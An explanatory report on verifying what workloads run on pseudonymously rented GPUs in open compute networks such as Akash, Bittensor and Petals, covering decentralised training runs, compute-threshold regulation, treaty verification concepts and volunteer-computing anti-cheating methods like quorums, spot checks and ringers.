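# Verifying What Runs on Anonymous Rented Computers in Open Compute Networks

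## How open compute networks work and what is trained on them

An open compute network lets strangers rent computer processors to one another over the internet, usually under pseudonyms. The processors are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and do most of the computation in modern AI. The provider owns the hardware, and the renter pays to use it and decides what runs on it. The network matches providers with renters, keeps the accounts and passes on the money. It may be a company, or a set of programs that no single company controls. An overseer is anyone outside the deal who has a reason to know what the machines are doing, such as a regulator or a treaty body.

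Some of these networks now train large language models, and others serve them to users. An overseer wants to know whether a machine's workload (the programs and data it processes) includes a restricted model. A model is restricted if a rule, a licence or an owner bars the parties from training or serving it.

### Who may join, and as what

Volunteer computing is the oldest form of open compute network. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, runs on computer time that people donate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts its peak at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Volunteers are not paid, and the project's scientists choose every job. BigScience's *Petals* applies the idea to language models. Each volunteer loads part of a model and joins others who hold the rest, so together they can run models of up to 405 billion parameters.

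On rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod, individuals with a few gaming cards and data centres with spare capacity can list their machines for rent. The company running the marketplace bills the renter and pays the provider. Almost anyone can open an account, but the company can refuse or close accounts, and it knows at least how each renter paid.

Token networks replace the company with a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single firm can alter it or shut it down. They pay in digital coins, or "tokens". Akash is a general marketplace of this type, while Bittensor's ledger hosts many "subnets", each a standing contest around one task. Providers, called miners, do the task, and other participants, called validators, score them. The ledger then pays out coins according to the scores. The subnet's owner writes the rules of the contest and so, in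 effect, picks the workload. Some subnets are rental businesses, such as Targon, which rents out machines that use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

A permissionless network is one that anyone can join as provider or customer without approval. Few networks are permissionless on both sides.

| Network | Who picks the workload | Who may provide machines | Who may rent |
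|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | The project's scientists | Anyone | Nobody else |
| Petals | Users, among the models that volunteers host | Anyone | Anyone, free of charge |
| Vast.ai, RunPod | The renter | Account holders the company accepts | Account holders the company accepts |
| Akash | The renter | Anyone | Anyone with the coins |
| A Bittensor subnet | The subnet's owner | Anyone who registers a key, pays the fee and has the hardware | Depends on the subnet |

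Developers also use the word "permissionless" loosely. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on volunteers' machines, applies it to its largest run, but *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Authorizer", a single service that checks each newcomer's software, assigns it a part of the model and controls how fast newcomers enter. Covenant-72B, a model trained on Bittensor, had no list of approved members, but taking part was expensive. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) expected every participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which *Orion-100B* (Cruz) prices at about $50 an hour. Cruz works on a rival system and has an interest in making this point, but almost nobody with a computer at home could have joined.

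### One rental, from listing to payment

On Akash, a provider installs the network's software on a machine and lists the number and type of its GPUs, its memory and its region. The provider writes this description, although third parties can vouch for it. A renter posts an order stating the resources wanted and a maximum price, and puts down a deposit that the ledger holds. Providers bid, the renter accepts one bid, and the ledger records a lease between the two parties' public keys. A public key is a long number that anyone can generate. It works as a pseudonym because only whoever generated it can sign messages that match it.

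The renter then sends a manifest, a short file that names the software package to start, directly to the provider. The manifest never appears on the ledger. The provider's machine fetches and starts the package, and the renter connects and loads the data the job needs. From then on the ledger moves money from the deposit to the provider at the agreed rate, until one side closes the lease or the deposit runs out.

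A renter can see only the part of the machine they rent. Software there reports a GPU type and a speed, but the renter cannot see other jobs on the same hardware or the building it is in. The provider can see much more, because whoever controls an ordinary machine can read its memory and disks. Even a provider who never reads them will notice the electricity bill and the volume of network traffic.

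The network's public ledger records keys, prices and times. An overseer who reads it can learn, for example, that one key paid another for eight GPUs over nine days, but not what the GPUs did. Company marketplaces have no public ledger, so an overseer depends on the records the company keeps and what the law can compel it to hand over. Those records may include a card number, and a name if the company verifies customers' legal identities through a know-your-customer check.

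Training networks tend to identify machines in the same minimal way. Psyche, a training network whose coordinating program runs on the Solana blockchain, connects participants using keys they generate themselves instead of internet addresses. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes the design, a machine can change its network connection without changing its identity.

### Weights, FLOP and hashes

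A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, called a token (unrelated to cryptocurrency tokens), measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Inference, or serving, means using the finished weights to answer requests, without changing them. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a training run can resume after a crash, and anyone who copies the final checkpoint has the trained model.

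A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. A rule of thumb gives the total. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again. Hence:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward total FLOP. Computing speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second.

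A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight in a checkpoint gives an entirely different one. For the hash functions in common use, nobody has published a way to build a second file that matches a given string. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment: a party can publish the hash now and show the file later, and anyone can check that the file hasn't changed. Akash's ledger stores a commitment of this kind, a hash of the renter's manifest, and the provider checks the manifest against it. The hash fixes which software package the two agreed on, but not what the package downloads once it is running, which usually includes the model's weights.

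### Training across the internet

Until recently the public internet was too slow for training. GPUs that share a training run normally exchange their corrections to the model after every step, through cables thousands of times faster than a home connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years over typical home upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

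DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, opened the field by cutting the traffic between sites by a factor of up to 500. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before averaging its changes with the others. This lowers model quality somewhat, and more so as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result. Later systems also compress what the sites send. Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed to less than a hundredth of their original size, so their GPUs were busy about 94 per cent of the time.

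Large companies use the same techniques among their own data centres, and policy writing often confuses the two cases. Kryś and colleagues propose separate terms. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates machines in several distant places, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the machines and no central entity coordinates them. No run had fully met the second definition when they wrote, but they class INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run by the company Prime Intellect, as decentralised because many independent parties supplied its hardware. The practical test is this looser one, whether many independent parties supply machines over the internet. The distinction matters to an overseer because distributed training involves a company that can be questioned. Kryś and colleagues add that both forms make it easier to split a run into pieces that each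 fall below a reporting threshold.

How much of the model a single provider holds depends on how the training run divides it. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B gave every participant a full copy. Pluralis's Agora system cuts the model into consecutive stages and gives each machine one stage, so a home GPU with little memory can take part. Avraham and colleagues present this as a guarantee that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This holds for the volunteers, and an overseer who seized one machine from the swarm would find a seventh of the model. But their diagram shows that services hosted by Pluralis take the checkpoints.

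Training can also look like inference to the provider. For INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model to reason better, Prime Intellect had machines across the internet generate trial answers, while a smaller group used the scored answers to update the weights. Providers of the answer-generating machines saw only a model answering questions. Epoch AI estimates that generating the answers used four times as much compute as the training itself.

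### How large the runs are

The table applies the rule of thumb to the main published runs, with one conventional run at the end for comparison.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP, about | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved parties |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved parties |
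| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone the Authorizer admitted |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | The developer, from cloud firms |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Community contributors |
| Marin 535B-A23B | November 2026 | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Conventional cluster |

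Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralised training run published so far, and it was open to strangers. On MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged it a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. It is still a real advance on its predecessors. Consilience, four times the size of INTELLECT-1, scored 24.2, about the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. Nous Research had planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens but moved on to other models long before reaching that total, saying in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had proved what it was meant to prove.

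It is unclear how many people helped train Covenant-72B. On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a cap of 20. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different identities on the ledger over the whole run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one party can also register several identities, so the true number could be below 70.

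Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest distributed training run over the open internet, to the team's knowledge. That is true by parameter count, but the run used only about a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. It ran for two days on 48 GPUs and stopped because of cost. The team rented all the machines, which were in five US data centres, so by Kryś and colleagues' definitions the run was distributed but not decentralised. The team lists opening it to strangers as future work. Its caution follows an earlier failure in June 2025, when overload and hostile participants brought down its permissionless 15-billion-parameter run almost at once. The team then went back to small test models for most of a year.

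Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on about 330 machines, most of them consumer GPUs connected over the internet. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times, according to the log. Each unit of compute produced 63 per cent as much training as it would have in a conventional cluster of data-centre GPUs. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's later 13-billion-parameter run as a systems test.

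BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April on a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the subnet that had produced Covenant-72B, whose team had since left. The model that appeared was much smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the 70-day contest that produced it in the summer of 2026. Miners took the current best checkpoint, improved it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission that measurably lowered the prediction error became the new best checkpoint, which happened 203 times. In the developers' own tests, which nobody has reproduced, the final model scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, higher than Covenant-72B.

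The contest is harder for an overseer to assess than any run in the table. Each miner chose the data, the hardware and the length of training, and submitted only a checkpoint. No one can say how much compute went into Teutonic-I, because the rule of thumb needs a token count and there is none. A successor with 110 billion parameters existed in August only as random starting weights, according to *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a model card by greyAll posted from an individual's account.

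### Growth, and the distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs of any kind was growing about fivefold a year. The biggest decentralised models had still used only about a thousandth of the compute used for models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

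Epoch AI considers much larger training runs over the internet technically feasible, but sees gathering enough machines as the obstacle. Folding@home, running at its peak for 100 days, would have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4's training run. A network with some $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From such comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it does not expect them to catch up with frontier training this decade.

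The record of 2026 so far supports the more cautious half of that forecast. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised training runs at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now, and no published run appears to come close. Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's earlier range, and each later run with a known total is smaller. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a training run that Open Athena, a nonprofit, finished on an ordinary cluster in November with five times Covenant-72B's compute. One slow year does not show that the trend has ended, and a single well-funded decentralised run could restore it.

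The gap in speed may also be wider than Epoch AI estimates. It puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 300 times slower than the largest data centres, but Lidin and colleagues' settings imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed 30 steps of 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens, in a round of about 21 minutes. With 16.9 participants and 72 billion parameters, that comes to about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres.

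### What "restricted" can mean

Two laws impose duties on developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

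Neither law forbids a training run above its threshold, and both place these duties on the developer rather than the owners of the GPUs. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the Californian one.

Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four of these set numerical limits, prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP in one case, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring for training from 10^22 FLOP upwards and for any cluster faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. This draft is not law, but under its terms Open Athena's model would be illegal, and INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would all need licensing or monitoring. Each Covenant participant's own equipment probably would too, since eight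 B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s.

A model of any size can also be restricted. Its weights may be stolen or leaked, as when someone posted Meta's first Llama model for public download in March 2023, although Meta had given it only to approved researchers. The owner may also publish the weights under a licence that bars certain people or uses, or a regulator may order the model out of service. In these cases the forbidden act is usually inference, which needs far less hardware than training. The eight B200s that Covenant-72B required of each participant together have well over a terabyte of memory, enough to hold a model of 500 billion parameters at two bytes each.

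## What an overseer would need to have proved

To rule out that a rented machine is training or serving a restricted model, an overseer has to establish five separate claims, and a check that proves one of them usually leaves the others unproven. Suppose a provider leases eight GPUs for 30 days to a renter who declares that the machine is training a small language model from scratch.

### Five claims

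Correctness means that a given output came from a given program, in this case that a checkpoint came from running the declared code on the declared data. An overseer who can confirm this knows that the training took place, but not where, or what else was running at the same time.

Program identity is the claim that the program is, or is not, a restricted model. A proof of correctness shows that a particular file produced an output, but someone still has to find out what the file is. If the rule limits the size of training runs, the parameter and token counts are enough to check compliance. A rule about one particular model is harder to check, because a hash identifies an exact copy of a leaked model but misses a copy with a single weight changed, which gives much the same answers.

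To establish the machine's identity, an overseer would need proof that the work ran on one particular piece of hardware. A network's records tie a job to a public key, and whoever holds the key can run the job on any machine they control. If the declared training ran somewhere else, the eight leased GPUs could have been used for other work all month.

Exclusivity is the claim that the machine did the declared work and nothing else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the problem as one where the operator declares some work and the verifier has to check that the GPU runs nothing else, such as hidden training.

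Completeness is the claim that every relevant machine and workload has been declared. The other four claims can all be true of the leased machine even if the provider is running a second, undeclared one.

Writers on the subject use these words differently. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses only two terms. Completeness means that all GPUs able to train a model are accounted for, and correctness means that the known ones are used as declared. Correctness in that sense includes exclusivity. When a compute network advertises "verified" work, it normally means only that the renter got the right output, which is a much weaker claim.

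### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how such claims fit together. In its scenario, a government or company has to declare which large collections of AI chips it owns and what it does with them. The verifier then aims to confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

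If all declared uses of the chips comply with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then no use breaks a rule. Neither subgoal is enough alone. A party whose declared jobs all comply could still train a forbidden model without declaring it, and a party that declares every hour of every chip could have spent some of those hours training a forbidden model.

Baker and colleagues split each subgoal in two. The verifier has to check both a declaration's accuracy and the properties of what it describes, because a true declaration can describe something forbidden. Undeclared work can happen on machines the verifier knows about or on machines it doesn't. Four of the five claims correspond roughly to these parts: correctness to accuracy, the identity of the program to its properties, exclusivity to undeclared work on known machines, and completeness to undeclared work on unknown ones. The scheme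 has no separate part for the identity of the machine because it assumes that owners declare their clusters. On a pseudonymous network, that identity has to be proved too.

A party that wants to cheat will choose whichever of the four parts is least well guarded, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. But Baker and colleagues note that someone could hide some work on declared machines and some on undeclared ones, with each amount too small to count as a violation but the total large enough. They suggest a buffer, for instance setting the threshold for each subgoal at half of what the rule allows.

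The two-way division is adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states' declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. The agency learned the importance of completeness in 1991, when it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should verify both properties, according to a US Department of Energy booklet. The agency still cannot always confirm completeness. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

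### What a renter needs and what an overseer needs

Compute networks designed their checks to protect renters. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of trusted execution environments behind Targon, the Bittensor rental subnet. Targon's providers are by design "anonymous and unverified", and its developers assumed that any of them might read a customer's memory, tamper with a job or copy a model. The system is therefore meant to protect the customer's weights and data from the owner of the hardware.

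*Double Blind Evals* (2026) identifies the two risks to a customer. The provider may look at the data, which is a failure of privacy, or run a different program and return false results, which is a failure of veracity. Hardware isolation guards against both unless the provider colludes with the chip's manufacturer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) likewise aims to protect a tenant who can see little of the platform and may face a hostile operator. All three designs are meant to protect the customer, and none addresses the possibility that the customer is the threat.

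An overseer has to consider it. The table compares the two positions for the 30-day lease.

| Claim | The renter | The overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Needs it, having paid for the work | Needs it |
| Identity of the program | Knows it already, having chosen the program | Needs it |
| Identity of the machine | Cares if the price or the security depends on it | Needs it, to count each machine once |
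| Exclusivity | Cares only if other jobs slow this one down | Needs it |
| Completeness | Has no use for it | Needs it |

On networks that sell answers from a named model, the customer also wants to know that the provider ran that model and not a cheaper one. Baker and colleagues call a requirement like this, to run a given workload, a positive rule, and they find that checking the accuracy of declarations is enough to verify it. A ban is a negative rule, and verifying one generally takes more than checking declarations.

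The difference is greatest when the renter and the provider both want the work hidden. If the renter asks for a restricted model and the provider runs it faithfully, every test of correctness will pass. The renter has no reason to complain, and any log or receipt the overseer receives comes from someone who gains by misleading the overseer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, treat this as the hardest of their four settings, where the host computer and the GPU may both have been modified or may be colluding. They write that ordinary remote attestation, in which a machine sends a signed report of its own state, fails there. They add that attestation and isolation tools, even where they work, do not show how a machine's resources are actually used.

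An honest provider could in principle help by reporting what is in an ordinary machine's memory. But if Targon's trusted execution environment works as intended, the provider cannot see a stolen model running inside it, even if they would be willing to report it to a regulator. An honest renter also cannot tell whether the provider is serving a restricted model on other GPUs in the same building, and has no commercial reason to find out.

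### What eight GPUs can do in a month

The gap between correctness and exclusivity can be put in numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to report how much computation each customer has done:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of processors

Utilisation is the share of the rated peak that a job achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a rated peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision commonly used for training, so 40 per cent utilisation gives about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds. For the leased machine:

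8 × 4 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Suppose the declared training job took 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly the size of Pluralis-13B, and the renter supplies a perfect proof that it ran on these GPUs exactly as described. That leaves 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 12 days of the month, unexplained. In that time, the GPUs could have sat idle, trained a second model with 5 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens, or served a restricted model with 70 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, serving would have processed about 24 billion tokens of text if it ran at the same useful speed. The proof is equally valid in all of these cases, so even a perfect proof of the declared job doesn't show what else the GPUs did.

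Measuring the total does not remove the need to check the declared job either. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden work a power meter can rule out. They have to assume that the declared work ran, because a meter cannot confirm it, and they leave that check to other methods, such as repeating the work or checking a cryptographic proof. Even with this assumption, they find that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly.

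The estimate of 3.3 × 10^21 unexplained FLOP assumes 40 per cent utilisation. If a skilled operator reached 50 per cent, the machine could do 10.4 × 10^21 FLOP in the month, and the unexplained part would rise to 5.4 × 10^21. Hidden work could also use a smaller number format. Nvidia's A100, an older chip, can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on the 16-bit floating-point numbers usual in training, so twice as many operations could fit into the same free time. An overseer who wants a safe upper limit has to assume the free time was used at the fastest rate the hardware allows.

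How much the gap matters depends on the rule. The strictest limit in the proposals for international agreements is a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. This machine could reach only about 10^23 FLOP in a year, so an overseer doesn't need to inspect its workload to know that it couldn't break the ban on its own in that time. But about 300 such machines, each with the same gap, would together have 10^24 FLOP to spare in a month, and about 145 could match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, leaving aside the losses from training across the internet. For a rule of this kind, the overseer's difficulty is almost entirely in establishing how many machines there are and whether anyone is using them together.

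A ban on serving a particular model is different, because someone could break it during the unexplained 12 days on one machine. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of high-end chips working for months, partly because small-scale use could fall within the margin of error of physical measurements. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

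### Whether a negative can be proved

The common objection that this kind of verification is hopeless because nobody can prove a negative is partly right. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but has no comparably simple way to prove that it has none. Similarly, it is feasible to show what a known team of engineers did last year, but much harder to show that no other team exists.

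But the objection is not true in general. One can prove that a box contains no red ball by taking out every ball and looking at it. Logicians call this proof by exhaustion, and it works whenever the number of cases is finite and known. Computing capacity is finite, and, as Harack and colleagues argue, the more of it a verifier can trace to acceptable work, the less is left for anything else.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could make this argument. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The leased machine has eight chips, which gives 5,760 chip-hours in a 720-hour month. The declared job accounts for about 3,470 of them. To prove the negative, the parties would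 have to show what the chips did in the remaining 2,290 or so. Evidence that the chips were idle would be acceptable.

For a whole population of machines, an overseer would need a list of every machine that could matter, each counted once, and an upper limit on each one's speed. The overseer would also need a checked account of the machines' working hours and evidence that they were idle or doing harmless work the rest of the time. Finally, the total computation left unexplained across all the machines would have to be too little to do what the rule forbids.

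Verification starts with a list of machines, which verifiers cannot get from declarations alone. Harack and colleagues warn that secret chip production would make an account based on known chips misleading. Scher and Thiergart would therefore follow chips from the factory onwards, which they consider more reliable than searching for hidden data centres. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, authorities would use sales records to check that owners had reported everything, and inspectors would visit suspicious sites. Governments might also buy broken chips to certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them unmonitored.

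Co-operation from the inspected party makes a large difference to verification. An IAEA article contrasts South Africa, which helped inspectors throughout a long and eventually successful check of its nuclear declarations, with North Korea, whose co-operation declined once problems surfaced. The agency could not conclude whether North Korea's first report was complete.

### What an open network lacks

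No open network has a reliable list of its machines. A listing covers only what the provider chooses to offer, and the same provider may own other GPUs or use the listed ones privately between leases. Monfared and colleagues observe that a chip's manufacturer also loses track of how the chip is used once it joins a decentralised network. In the peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues describe, other machines replace those that drop out without anyone's approval. One person can also register many keys and pose as many people, which is called a Sybil attack, so counting keys does not give the number of owners.

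Working hours are better documented, but only in part. If a provider on Akash describes its hardware truthfully, an overseer can use the public ledger to fill in every term of the formula except utilisation, then assume maximum utilisation to calculate an upper limit on the computation done under a lease. That might be enough for the many leases too small to matter under a training limit. The upper limit doesn't cover hours outside any lease, or help with a customer who uses many keys. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* finds a similar weakness among ordinary cloud companies, whose customers could spread work across several of them. It recommends that the companies share information, but a marketplace that runs on a blockchain has no company to do this.

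Nobody on an open network has to declare a workload to an outsider, and Akash's ledger holds only a hash of the manifest. An overseer could demand declarations by law, but would first need to know whom to ask.

Evidence of idle time is even harder to get. Kimpson's method needs a current sensor that the verifier owns, attached to a known GPU, and assumes that the operator cannot tamper with it. An inspector can arrange this in a data centre with a known address, but few people would want such sensors in volunteers' homes. Baker and colleagues give a related worry as the reason for their high threshold. A hundred high-end gaming GPUs have about the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule covering tens of AI chips would require a verifier to check that nobody had secretly collected a hundred gaming cards. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had consumer GPUs of this general kind.

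The framework covers large decentralised collections of chips only if a single entity controls them. A renter who leases 300 machines might count as such an entity. It is less clear that a swarm of independent volunteers would, although it could do the same training.

The draft treaty would solve the problem of the list by moving chips into monitored centres. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep control of them and house them there. An overseer could then count the machines and attach sensors to them, but a network confined to those centres would no longer be open to anybody with a GPU at home.

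## Checking by repeating the work

The simplest way to check a result from an unknown machine is to give the same job to another machine and compare the answers. Volunteer computing projects adopted this method decades before open compute networks existed, and their experience shows how much extra computing it takes and when it fails.

### Cheating for points

SETI@home, which opened in May 1999, sent volunteers radio telescope recordings to search for signals from other civilisations. Each job covered 107 seconds of data from a narrow band of frequencies, and the volunteer's computer returned a short list of possible signals. The project's own account, *SETI@home* (2025), reports about a million active participants at its peak and roughly 6 × 10^23 operations in total, slightly more than training Covenant-72B took.

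SETI@home did not pay its volunteers, but its website ranked them by how much computing they had contributed, and some cheated to climb the ranking. The project's director, David Anderson, told Biersdorfer that people seemed to have tampered with fewer than 1 per cent of the jobs (*The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats*, 2001). Even so, in some months half of the project's resources went into catching cheats. Staff could cancel a cheat's account, but the cheat could open another. In a forum post reported in Neowin's *SETI@home to investigate "cheating"*, Anderson acknowledged a recent increase in cheating and promised new "cheat resistant" software.

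Honest volunteers sent wrong results too. Some ran their processors faster than the manufacturer intended, others let them overheat, and some versions of the program had bugs. A checking system has to catch these errors as well as deliberate ones, and usually cannot distinguish the two.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a paid network for AI inference and argues that volunteers had no motive to cheat because volunteer computing pays nothing. But some SETI@home volunteers cheated to gain a place in a public ranking, and coins that people can sell should attract more cheats than a ranking did.

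### Quorums and trusted machines

The promised software was BOINC, a general platform for volunteer computing, and SETI@home moved to it in 2005. As Anderson (2019) explains in *BOINC*, the server sends each job to two computers with unrelated owners and accepts the output if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit on attempts. The required number of matching results is called a quorum. Einstein@Home, a BOINC project that looks for pulsars, used a quorum of three in its first year and two after that. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) reports that the matching results had to come from different volunteers' machines, and that one of the project's searches alone had produced about 176 million results.

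Comparing results fails when a cheat can guess the answer. Most large numbers are not prime, for example, so two people who always answered "not prime" without doing any work would usually agree with each other and be right. Anderson proposes making the program return extra output that depends on the intermediate steps. SETI@home's program similarly reported the strongest candidate of each type, even when none was strong enough to count as a detection, so the server had something to compare for every job.

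BOINC can compare outputs without identifying exactly what software produced them. Projects can let volunteers compile their own version of the program, and SETI@home eventually adopted many of the faster versions its volunteers wrote.

Running every job twice halves a project's effective capacity. BOINC reduces this loss through adaptive replication. For each combination of machine and program version, the server counts consecutive results that pass comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, it repeats only some of that machine's jobs, and the chance of a repeat falls towards zero as the count grows. In SETI@home, a failed comparison put the machine back under full checking until it had returned several valid results. These rules cut the overhead from half of the computing power to a few per cent, but they depend on most machines being reliable and staying long enough to build a record.

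### Spot checks and planted answers

How much repetition a project needs depends on how many of its participants are dishonest. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta simulated a project with 200 machines, up to a fifth of them run by saboteurs, and compared ways of reducing the share of wrong results to one in a million.

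Voting accepts an answer once a set number of machines have returned it. Each extra vote cuts errors by a constant factor, but that factor is small when a fifth of the machines are dishonest. Sarmenta extrapolated from simulated results and calculated that voting alone would make the project more than 32 times slower.

Spot-checking repeats much less work. The server checks a random sample of each machine's results, and if it finds a false one, it bans the machine and discards everything the machine has submitted. Checking a tenth of the work slows the project by only about 11 per cent. But the remaining error rate falls only in proportion to the amount of work each machine does, so spot-checking alone takes a long time to bring it down to one in a million.

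Sarmenta's third method, credibility, combines the first two. The server estimates the probability that a result is correct from the number of machines that agree on it and the number of spot checks those machines have passed. It repeats the job until that probability reaches a target, which takes many repeats for new machines and few or none for machines with a long record. With this method, the project ran about three times slower instead of 32 times slower.

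Bans have little effect if a saboteur can return under a new name. For spot-checking without enforceable bans, Sarmenta gives this approximate upper bound:

share of wrong results ≤ share of saboteurs ÷ (share of work checked × jobs done before leaving)

If a fifth of the machines are dishonest and the server checks a tenth of the work, saboteurs who leave after ten jobs raise the bound on the error rate to 20 per cent, which is no better than having no checks. A variant of the credibility method that also treats every vote as a spot check reached one error in a million with about 2.5 times the computing work, even without bans. But it still assumes that saboteurs make up a limited share of the machines, which nobody can be sure of on a network where anyone can register many keys.

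Philippe Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed planting known answers inside the jobs. Their method suits searches, such as trying every possible key to a code. The organiser works out the results for a few secret inputs in the range it is about to assign, and adds those results to the list the participant must look for. A participant who searches the whole range will find and report all the planted items, called ringers. Someone who stops early will probably miss some, and cannot tell which items are planted. Anderson pointed out to Biersdorfer that the method shows the computer did all its work but does not guarantee that its answer is correct.

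A training run has no obvious place for a ringer, because nobody knows the final weights until the run ends. Inference is easier to test, since a customer can ask a question whose exact output they have already computed. Lin and Zhang propose using such tests to admit new providers.

These methods all work only if participants cannot tell which jobs the organiser will check. Golle and Stuart Stubblebine suggested giving out most jobs once and some twice or more, so that participants could not know when cheating was safe. Lin and Zhang's network would select jobs to audit only after delivery, using a public random number released once the records were fixed. Anyone could repeat the selection, so the operator could not skip an audit unnoticed.

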